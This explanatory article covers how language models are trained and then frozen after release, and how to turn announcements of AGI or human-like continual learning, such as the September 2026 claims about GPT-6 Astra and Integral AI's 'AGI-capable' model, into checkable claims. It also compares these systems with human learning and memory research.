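# How to assess promises of imminent artificial general intelligence that learns like humans

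## How language models are trained and released, and what the promises add

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the range and level of human cognitive ability, although definitions differ considerably. In September 2026, senior executives of Nvidia and OpenAI said that AGI had arrived, and start-ups are raising money on the promise of systems that learn on the job as people do. Current products do not learn this way. A new employee whose manager corrects her on Monday does better on Tuesday. A released language model will often follow the same correction until the conversation ends, but the correction does not carry over to later conversations unless something outside the model stores it and adds it to the model's input.

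Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, centred an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) on this contrast. He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and co-write essays. When he rewrote a bad paragraph himself partway through an essay and showed the model the result, its suggestions became good. But the model lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended, while his human editors kept getting better. This is one user's experience with the models of mid-2025, and newer ones start from a higher level, but the cause is how developers make and release models, which has changed little.

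### From random numbers to a released model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights hold what the model has learned, but a specialist shown a few of them (−0.180, say, or 0.191) would struggle to tell what the model was for, as Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* points out.

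The weights start out random, and training improves them by gradient descent. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training software compares this with the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability p, the usual measure of error, the loss, is −ln p: about 0.7 when p is one half, about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Calculus then yields a slope for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Every weight takes a small step downhill:

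new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.01 and a slope of 0.5, a weight of 0.191 becomes 0.186. Training then adjusts the weights again for each new batch of text. Facts and skills end up spread over a great many weights, and no engineer writes a fact into a particular one.

Pretraining is this procedure at full scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model is trained on billions or trillions of examples. Its weights change throughout. The developer chooses the data, and staff and contractors collect material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and adjust the mix. Unlike a child or an apprentice, the model does not influence what it is given to learn from next. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does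 not yet work well as an assistant.

Post-training also changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer runs more gradient descent on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule rewards or penalises them, and the weights shift so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. It is a little less clear who chooses the data in reinforcement learning, because the model writes the attempts it learns from, but the developer still sets the tasks and the scoring.

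Laboratories combine these steps in different ways. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, first trains a separate expert model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company then merges the experts by distillation. A single student model writes its own answers, and training pulls its probabilities towards those of the experts.

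At some point the developer stops training, saves the weights, tests that snapshot and releases it. The model is then frozen, meaning its weights stay the same while people use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID (the official name of one release) refers to one fixed snapshot, that it never updates the weights behind an existing ID, and that an improved version gets a new ID. Some earlier models also have a shorter alias that points to the most recent snapshot, so the alias can switch from one set of frozen weights to another. The software that routes requests, the safety filters and the rules for picking each word can also change, which sometimes causes small differences in behaviour. So if a model acts differently in March than it did in February, that does not mean it has been learning.

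### What happens during use

Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. It uses the model's weights but does not change them. The data at this stage come from the user and from whatever the surrounding software adds, such as search results. *Teaching AI to learn*, published by the news site Transformer, notes that telling a chatbot it did well has no effect on its weights. A model that writes out pages of intermediate steps before it replies uses more computation, but with the same weights.

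The contents of the context window do change from moment to moment. The window holds the text and other input that a model can take into account at one time, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory, as distinct from the text the company trained the model on. Windows have grown quickly. Claude Opus 4.1 had room for 200,000 tokens, while all four current models in Anthropic's *Models overview* take a million, or about a dozen novels at Transformer's rate of 25 novels to two million tokens. But accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

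In-context learning is a model's ability to improve at a task using information in its context window. A model given ten invented words and their meanings can use them in the next sentence, though its weights have not changed. The transformer, the network design behind most leading models, partly explains this. Its attention mechanism lets the computation for each new token draw on the tokens before it, and pretraining has shaped the weights to exploit patterns in those tokens. The new information is held in temporary intermediate results. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated the effect in 2020.

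Whether that counts as learning depends partly on how the word is defined. Transformer uses it only for changes to the weights. By that standard, a chatbot that seems to remember a returning user has not learned about them, because the company stores facts from earlier chats in a separate database and feeds them back in. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies memory by how long it can influence the computation and whether it can change during inference. It counts the contents of the context window as real but short-lived memory. The improvement in Patel's session would readily be called learning in a person, but it does not last long.

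The remaining way to improve a product is to release a new model version. The developer trains again, which changes the weights, and again decides what goes in. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on continued pretraining, in which developers start from the existing weights and mix a small sample of old text into the new. One study it cites did this with models of up to 10 billion weights and found almost no loss of performance on the original material. Transformer's account, that an update means retraining on everything the model already learned plus the new material, is therefore too strong. Monday's correction could reach the weights through continued pretraining if the developer collects it and thinks it worth including. It would then arrive in a later release, for every user at once, as one example among a vast number. Every few months, the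 person who made the correction would get a better-trained model that is still unfamiliar with them.

### Architecture, training method, deployment

Announcements often conflate a model's architecture, training method and deployment arrangement, though each can vary separately. The architecture is the design of the network, such as the transformer. The training method is the procedure that sets the weights, such as gradient descent on next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning. The deployment arrangement determines whether the weights stay fixed after release, who may change them and how often.

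The transformer architecture doesn't prevent models from learning after release, though people commonly say it does. A company could run gradient descent overnight on the day's conversations. Google already lets business customers adjust its Gemini models by training small sets of extra weights while the base model stays unchanged. According to Hou and colleagues, the assumption in continual learning research that learning happens in a dedicated stage before deployment reflects the setting in which the field developed and isn't intrinsic to its goal.

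Developers freeze a model's weights partly by choice, because test reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) claim in *In-Cell Learning* that losing these, rather than the computing time, is the main drawback of updating a deployed model. That claim calls for some caution, since they are proposing a technique to avoid this problem. Freezing is also partly due to the limits of training methods. Updating the weights overnight would tend to damage older abilities (catastrophic forgetting), and no laboratory could promise customers that the updated model was as good as the previous one.

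Two lines of research at Google show how the three can change separately. Titans changes the architecture by adding a small memory module whose weights update during use, while the main network stays frozen. The "sleep" method, which Google Research publicised in October 2026, changes the schedule. A model gathers new information in short-term components while it works, then goes offline to move that information into slower, longer-lasting weights. Its inventors say it operates within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people set, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. The method is still research, not a shipped product. A company could also release a new architecture and freeze its weights on the first day, so the words "new architecture" in a press release are not evidence that a model learns after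 release.

### What the announcements promise

Continual learning means gaining new knowledge and skills from a stream of experience while keeping those already learned. In the classical formulation that Hou and colleagues set out, tasks arrive one after another, each with its own data and loss. After task k, the learner should have a low total loss, L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ, over every task so far, even though most or all of the earlier data is unavailable. Task k is easy to learn on its own, but it is hard to do so while keeping the losses on earlier tasks low.

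The short definition leaves open where the learning is stored. Classical research put it in the weights, while Hou and colleagues now also count notes, skill libraries and other parts of the software around the model. By that wider definition, a model whose weights never change learns continually if it keeps good notes. A model's weights can also change without any continual learning. In a November 2026 preprint from the University of Illinois and five other American universities, a model edited some of its own weights and gained up to 6.6 percentage points on held-out maths problems. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, as The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) explains.

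Companies use this latitude in their promises. Noeri, a start-up that announced $110 million in funding in November 2026, complains that today's models are frozen after training and offers "a living system" that grows more capable the longer it works. Noeri says the system will improve instructions, tools and the surrounding software, but the model's own weights only "where it pays off". A person must approve each change. The product may be very useful, but a customer could run it for a year without any change to the model's weights.

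Learning like a human is harder than learning continually. Patel's test is an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences, channel and audience as deeply as a human editor would. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such a system would have to gather its own training data from arbitrary new experience, work out what problem it faced, and absorb the result without overwriting old memories. In another essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel expects laboratories to release something they call continual learning well before it reaches the human level, which he thinks may take five to ten years longer.

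With this background, we can distinguish three promises that are often made together: that AGI is here, that it will come by a certain date, and that a new system learns like a human.

The claim that AGI is here is about a system that already exists. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither offered a definition or a test. The claim that AGI will come by a certain date is a forecast, which nobody can check until the date passes, though one can ask what would count as success. Patel is unusually careful here and gives separate even-odds dates for separate abilities: 2028 for an AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish, and 2032 for one that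 learns any white-collar job as easily as a person. The promise of human-like learning is about how a system learns and what results from it. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Oak Lab, which the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, as the two explain in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

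Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things outside their direct training. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* presents their view alongside those of researchers who disagree. If breadth is the test, a frozen model can pass it and still retain none of the corrections users give it. A robot with modest abilities that learned new chores as a child does, and remembered them, would fulfil the promise about learning without being close to AGI. A forecast for 2030 may be sound even if no system today is AGI or learns like a human.

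News coverage can accidentally combine the promises. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes AGI as AI that can "learn and reason like humans", so a reader may think Brockman claimed that Astra learns like a human, but the remarks it quotes from him don't include that claim.

An assessment therefore starts by identifying which promise is being made, with its definition, test and date. The next questions are what human learning involves, where the system stores what it learns, whether and how its weights change after release, and what the published tests measure. It is worth asking only then whether any missing ability matters for general intelligence, how earlier promises and doubts turned out, and how much the announcement should change a forecast.

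## Turning an announcement into a claim that can be checked

Many announcements about AGI leave out something a reader would need in order to prove them wrong. Jensen Huang's post of 6 September 2026 consisted of three words, "AGI has arrived", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. It names no system and no standard. The remedy is to rewrite the announcement before looking at the evidence, with an entry for each of these:

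1. The system: the exact model and release, with whatever tools and memory software come with it.
2. The ability: what the system can supposedly do or learn, in terms a stranger could observe.
3. The definition of AGI, who published it and when.
4. The date on which the claim should hold. For "AGI is here" that is today.
5. The evidence offered, and which system produced it.
6. Who could check it, meaning outsiders with access to the system and no stake in the answer.
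7. A result that would show the claim to be false.

Some entries will stay blank. An assessor often has to fill them in, but the resulting question then differs somewhat from the speaker's claim. The definition matters most because it largely determines what would count as a failure.

### What the definitions require of learning

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition does not mention learning, so a frozen model that did most jobs better than people would qualify, unless those jobs required learning that lasts. Others also tend to change the wording when they repeat it. Fortune (2026) writes "all economically valuable work" instead of "most", and The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems generally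 smarter than humans. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reject that kind of measure because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework includes learning. It grades a system on performance (how it compares with people at a given task) and generality (the range of tasks where it reaches the chosen threshold), according to *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts, an "expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults and a "virtuoso" at least the 99th. General systems, unlike narrow ones, can also handle metacognitive tasks such as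 learning new skills, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The framework sets no minimum time for which a system must retain a new skill.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind added a list of ten cognitive abilities. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the list together with a public contest to build the tests, so at that point it was a plan for measurement. The list separates learning (acquiring new knowledge through experience and instruction) from memory (storing and retrieving it over time). A system that learns quickly and then forgets would score higher on learning than on memory. DeepMind's protocol tests the system and a representative sample of adults on the same tasks, which are kept out of the system's training data, and then places the system within the human range for each ability.

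Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take these abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from over a century of work on ability tests. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. One of the ten, long-term memory storage, measures retention, with 4 points for new associations, 3 for the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. In the sample tasks, the system has to summarise the ending of a novel draft the user showed it yesterday, or format a balance sheet to a standard they discussed earlier in the week.

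GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57. Both scored 0 on memory storage. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed only those two models, so the zeros are for systems at least a year old. Nobody seems to have published a score for Astra.

People grade these tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals. The score depends heavily on whether a grader lets the system consult saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and searches over stored documents as "capability contortions", where a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. A grader who checks only whether the balance sheet is correct might award points that Hendrycks and colleagues would withhold.

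The total can also hide a missing ability. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on storage scores 90, although Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would have a form of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone should call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same data with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5's four sub-scores for working memory are 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 43.8 and their geometric mean is given as 1.9 rather than 0, apparently because a tiny number replaces the zero. The system that scored 90 would get 0 with a true zero on storage, or about 25 with the same replacement. The right average depends on whether other abilities can make up for missing memory, which a scoring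 rule can't determine.

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, requires much less of AGI. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It expected AGI to develop in four stages. In the first, "competent" AGI, a system works in a specific domain under close supervision and carries out related tasks over days. It detects gaps in its knowledge but doesn't reliably fill them, and it refines its actions using contextual memory, so its learning only has to last as long as the context.

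*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet, dated 30 December 2024, that uses tasks rather than abilities as its test. The bet is between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The ten tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Both men agree that completing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Only one task, mastering the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, directly tests whether a system can acquire a skill, and none requires it to retain what it has learned until the following week.

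ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles and games, defines AGI solely by the ability to learn. A system is AGI if it can acquire any skill a human can, and do so as efficiently. This standard is very demanding, and no finite set of games could establish that a system meets it.

### One model, opposite verdicts

| Definition | Published | Learning it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
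| OpenAI's charter | 2018 | None stated | Undecided |
| Marcus and Brundage | December 2024 | Basics of a new video game, in minutes or hours | Undecided |
| Forrester | August 2025 | Improvement within a session | Passes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | October 2025 | New facts, preferences and procedures, recalled days later | Fails if nothing carries over between sessions |

In its own scoring of Astra, Forrester found that the model clearly builds tools, since it wrote its own software libraries while working out unfamiliar games. Forrester rated collaboration as weak because today's models do not adapt to a person's preferences over months. It judged that self-learning only just crossed the threshold, because "the learning dies with the run". Forrester still concluded that AGI is here but barely competent.

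Given the same description, Astra would not meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. A system whose learning ends with the session can't recall yesterday's draft or this week's accounting standard, so it would lose the points for storage and could not reach 100, however good its mathematics. Forrester could accept all these facts and keep its verdict, because the disagreement is over what should be called AGI. A version of Astra with saved notes might win back some of the points, so the entry for the system has to mention memory software.

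Forrester's definition of AGI refers to goals "across domains", but its first stage, "competent AGI", requires only effective work within a specific domain. A system can therefore earn that label without showing much generality. Forrester also writes that this stage came a year earlier than anyone thought possible, though its own forecast was for some time between 2026 and 2030.

### Integral AI's "AGI-capable" model

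In December 2025 Integral AI, a Tokyo start-up founded by two former Google researchers, announced "the world's first AGI-capable model". Unusually, the company also defined the term, using three criteria. The system must teach itself entirely new skills in unfamiliar domains, without existing datasets or human intervention. It must learn without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects. And it must use no more total energy to learn a skill than a human would.

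These criteria all concern learning, but they leave out breadth and retention. A robot could meet them by safely and efficiently teaching itself to fold towels, even if it lost that skill while learning to wash dishes.

The energy criterion could be tested once someone settles what to count. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* assumes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Someone who takes 50 hours to learn a skill would then use 1 kilowatt-hour of brain energy, or 5 kilowatt-hours if we count the whole body, which uses roughly 100 watts. The machine's result may depend entirely on whether the energy spent on earlier training counts. The safety criterion also needs a number, because no trial can prove that side effects will never occur. A tester could require a fixed number of hours without any incident from an agreed list.

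The company's evidence falls well short of its criteria. Integral AI reports that robots learned new skills in real-world environments without human supervision, but it does not list the skills, give success rates or energy use, or name an outside tester. RoboHorizon's *Integral AI Claims AGI Breakthrough With 'World Model'* describes two demonstrations. In the first, according to chief executive Jad Tarifi, the model started from a blank slate and mastered Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle that requires planning ahead because one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The second was a logistics planning project for Honda's research arm. Both may be real achievements, but they cover a small range of skills. RoboHorizon noted that the company had set its own criteria and then declared that it had met them, with no independent verification. No later outside test has come to light, though a trial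 of a small company's system could easily go unnoticed.

The term "AGI-capable" seems to mean capable of becoming AGI, which is a forecast and needs a date. Danaylov (2025), in *Did Integral AI’s Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, interviewed Tarifi and wrote that AGI, or at least its foundation, "may have just arrived". By Danaylov's account, Tarifi argues that the model can scale toward AGI, and Integral AI's own release calls the model "still in its infancy". A reader who takes "AGI-capable" to mean that the model has the capabilities of an AGI is greatly overstating the company's claim.

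The announcement could be rewritten as this question: *By 31 December 2027, will one Integral AI system learn at least eight out of ten new physical tasks in a test run by a laboratory with no financial tie to the company?* It would need rules along these lines:

- The laboratory picks the tasks after the company hands over the system, and nobody supplies task data or helps during learning.
- The system gets as much practice time as the median of twenty adult beginners needed, and its computers use no more than 100 watts on average over that time.
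- It must match the beginners' median final performance, with no incident from the agreed list.
- The laboratory tests each task again after thirty days without practice.

If there were seven successes or fewer, the answer would be no. If no such test takes place, the result should be recorded as "not demonstrated", which is weaker than "false". The thirty-day test goes beyond Integral AI's criteria, so an assessor who wants to hold the company strictly to its own definition should leave that test out. The company deserves credit for publishing criteria that make a test like this possible.

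### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

The AGI claims of September 2026 came with plenty of evidence but no definition to judge it by. At the launch briefing, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. On when AGI was created, he said "I think it might be about this model", according to Gizmodo. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The Next Web, citing the Washington Post, wrote that he had told reporters the model qualifies. It is hard to think of a test result that would contradict the hedged version, but the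 version in The Next Web could be tested if it came with a definition.

Before the announcement, Brockman praised Alan Turing for seeing that "intelligent" was not well defined and replacing it with a test that a machine could pass or fail (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

Neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition or threshold, so AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The results it collected include OpenAI's own figures of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. In an outside test by ARC Prize, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness (the software around the model). Some of the other proposed dimensions had no direct result, and AGI Society notes that the field has no generally accepted test for AGI. When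 ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it held to that when Astra achieved one.

Forrester reports that Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". That is true of Huang's three-word post, but it would be an unfair judgement of Astra, because outside evidence was public by then.

Some of the evidence in circulation, however, came from another system. Within days of these statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society treats the result as evidence of what OpenAI is developing and does not count it in Astra's record. Companies often have several models, and it is easy to credit the one in the news with the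 best work of all of them. Marcus and Brundage's rule against this bars dividing the ten tasks among ten completely separate systems, but it allows some tailoring within modest limits, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task.

Brockman works for OpenAI, whose charter defines AGI, so it is reasonable to use that definition for his claim: *By 30 June 2027, will tests show that GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, outperforms people at most economically valuable work?* An outside panel could draw 100 occupations at random, weighted by total wages, and set a typical week's work in each. Astra would get the same briefing as a new contractor and no further help. Graders would compare its work with that of experienced staff, without knowing who did which. If Astra beats the median worker in more than 50 occupations, the answer is yes; otherwise, it is no.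 The charter does not exclude physical work, so jobs such as bricklaying and nursing stay on the list and might decide the result on their own. The panel could also sensibly limit the question to desk jobs, but it would have to decide that before testing starts.

Huang's post didn't define AGI, so the assessor has to choose a definition. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the question becomes whether, by 30 June 2027, three graders with no tie to OpenAI or Nvidia will each give the same release 100 points. The graders would spread the memory tasks over a week and allow only the memory features that ordinary customers have. If Forrester is right that Astra doesn't retain what it learns after a run ends, the answer will be no. Astra could still do well on the question about paid work.

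Rules like these usually need revision. Marcus and Brundage later specified the length and quality of the obituaries in their list, and they narrowed the mathematics task to proofs that rest on existing formal libraries, with success required on 20 papers out of 20. The "Pulitzer-caliber" standard still depends on the judges' taste. Marcus and Brundage also let the judges count a task as achieved if it is technically feasible, even if nobody has built a system for it, which is more generous than requiring a demonstration but also more open to argument. Even so, the terms were clear enough for outsiders to forecast the result. In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to the site's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

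### Definitions chosen after the result

If people can choose the definition of AGI after seeing the result, they can reach whichever verdict they like. Huang's declaration that AGI had arrived was his second of 2026, and he cited the popularity of AI agents for the first, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Gizmodo reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" earlier in the year, before the company's president welcomed everyone to the AGI era.

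Critics can shift standards too. Forrester accuses Marcus of helping to write one definition of AGI and then shifting the debate to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Marcus did help write that definition, as one of Hendrycks's co-authors. But the bet dates from December 2024, before both the definition and Astra, so he can't have designed it to exclude Astra. A weaker version of the complaint is more convincing. Marcus has published several standards, including a 2022 proposal in which success at three out of five tasks was enough, and someone with several standards can cite whichever one gives the answer they want.

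Forrester is also right that the tasks are hard. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the ten push to the limits of the most proficient humans. A system needs eight to pass, so it must complete at least two of those four. Passing would be strong evidence of generality. But most people would fail, so a system's failure would not show that it falls short of ordinary human ability, and anyone who cites the bet against Astra should say so.

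An assessor can often catch criteria written to fit a result by comparing dates. Forrester published its criteria thirteen months before it applied them to Astra. Integral AI says it settled its criteria during the research stage, but it announced them in the same release as its success, so outsiders can't confirm the order. If the speaker has no earlier definition, the assessor should choose one and write it down before reading the results, and also report the verdict under a rival definition.

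## What human lifelong learning involves, and how far models differ

Learning like a human involves several abilities, and a system can have some without the others. For example, it might learn a card game from two examples and forget it within days. A tester can check at least six abilities separately: learning from few examples, retaining what was learned for years, transferring it to new tasks, choosing what to learn, learning from delayed or ambiguous feedback, and learning while acting. People are not equally good at all six. The tester needs to assess a model on each ability twice, once for training, when its weights change, and once for a session, when they don't.

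### Six properties, and how good people are at them

Children often attach a new word to the right kind of thing after hearing it once or twice, but how fast anyone learns depends heavily on what they already know. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game, so that ladders no longer looked climbable and monsters no longer looked dangerous. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, this increased the time players needed from under two minutes to over twenty. A frontier model also benefits from background knowledge and will often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its context window. Models learn much more slowly during training. Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts producing worked examples. One common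 reinforcement learning method also has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

Human memory can last for decades, but most of it fades. The psychologist Harry Bahrick tested people who had studied Spanish at school up to fifty years earlier. They had lost a lot in the first few years, then kept much of the rest for another 25 years. A fair test of retention should therefore allow some loss. A frozen model retains what is stored in its weights better than Bahrick's volunteers retained their Spanish, because the weights don't change, but it is far worse than people at retaining what it encounters after training.

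People most often fall short of their reputation as learners when they have to transfer what they learned from one problem to another. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About one student in ten solved the problem unaided. About three in ten solved it if they had just read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army between several roads. Roughly three quarters solved it once the researchers hinted that the story might help.

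How well training transfers in models is an open question. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't fully transfer to long tasks, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

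Babies begin choosing what to learn before they can talk. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson found in 2015 that eleven-month-olds who had seen a toy apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it afterwards, while those who had seen one float in mid-air tended to drop it. A language model in pretraining learns from whatever data the developer selects. Some game-playing agents have more influence over what they learn from. Agent57, which earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of a well-known Atari set.

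A new employee mostly gets delayed and ambiguous feedback, and people learn from it less reliably than one might assume. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that experts develop trustworthy intuition only where the environment is regular and they have had enough chance to learn its patterns. Still, some people do learn to run a company or a campaign from a few attempts that each last years. Patel argues that current training can't do this, because it needs tasks that are "grindable". A thousand copies of a model can try to build the same missing software feature, each in its own copy of the code, but nobody can rerun an election a thousand times. Even online shopping is hard to practice this way, because although checking whether an order went through is easy, Amazon would block a thousand bots trying the same checkout.

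Finally, people learn while they act. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, stopped learning before it met its human opponents, and its win rate eventually levelled off. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports some leading players' guess that this happened because each region has only about 200 players in that league, so they met AlphaStar repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. The evidence is anecdotal, but only the human players could have improved from one match to the next. A current language model falls between people and AlphaStar, since it can adjust to an error message while it works but starts the next session without that experience.

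### Fast and slow memory in the brain

How can a brain store a new fact in seconds without damaging old ones? The most influential answer is the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in 1995. It gives the work to two structures that learn at different speeds:

1. An experience, such as a first meal at a new restaurant, activates a pattern of neurons across the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which handles perception, language and general knowledge.
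2. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, binds that pattern together within one or a few exposures. Few of its neurons take part in any one memory, so two similar meals leave distinct records.
3. When a smell or a street name later revives part of the pattern, the hippocampus fills in the rest.
4. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus replays recent patterns, and the neocortex also revisits older ones. Each replay changes the connections in the neocortex only slightly.
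5. After many replays, the neocortex can produce the memory, or at least its gist, with little help.

The slowness of the fourth step helps protect existing knowledge. McClelland and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that had already learned some facts about birds and fish. When they trained it only on penguins, which are birds that swim and can't fly, it learned quickly but began making mistakes about the other animals. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old examples, it learned more slowly but retained the earlier facts.

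Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland revised the theory in 2016. They argued that replay favours experiences that matter to the animal's goals, rather than repeating the day's events in proportion to how often they happened. They also accepted that the neocortex can learn fast when new material fits what it already knows. Rats that had learned which flavours went with which places could learn a new pair in a single trial, and soon no longer needed the hippocampus to remember it.

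After a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, although he kept many old ones. In recordings from rats, neurons that fire together while the animal explores tend to fire together again when it sleeps. This replay happens in bursts, and interrupting them impairs the rat's spatial learning. Researchers still dispute whether vivid memories ever become independent of the hippocampus, and how much of sleep's benefit to human memory comes from replay.

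A frozen language model is a little like Molaison in that it has its old knowledge and can hold a conversation but keeps nothing new. The comparison slightly overstates the model's abilities, because Molaison did get better over several days at tracing a shape in a mirror, even though he didn't remember practising. A frozen model has something like the fast store (its context window) and the slow one (its weights), but it lacks the fourth step, which a few research methods modelled on sleep are designed to supply.

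### How much language a child needs

Language is the best area for comparing quantities, because researchers can count the words that children and models are exposed to. Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, cite studies that estimate a child's exposure at about 50 million words by the age of five, when children handle syntax much as adults do. The LessWrong essay gives a figure of around 100 million for a twelve-year-old. The BabyLM limit is therefore reasonable, though it is about twice the estimate for a five-year-old.

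The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists three stages of pretraining: over 30 trillion tokens, then about 5 trillion, then hundreds of billions. These fit the commonly reported total of 36 trillion. Dividing that total by 100 million gives 360,000.

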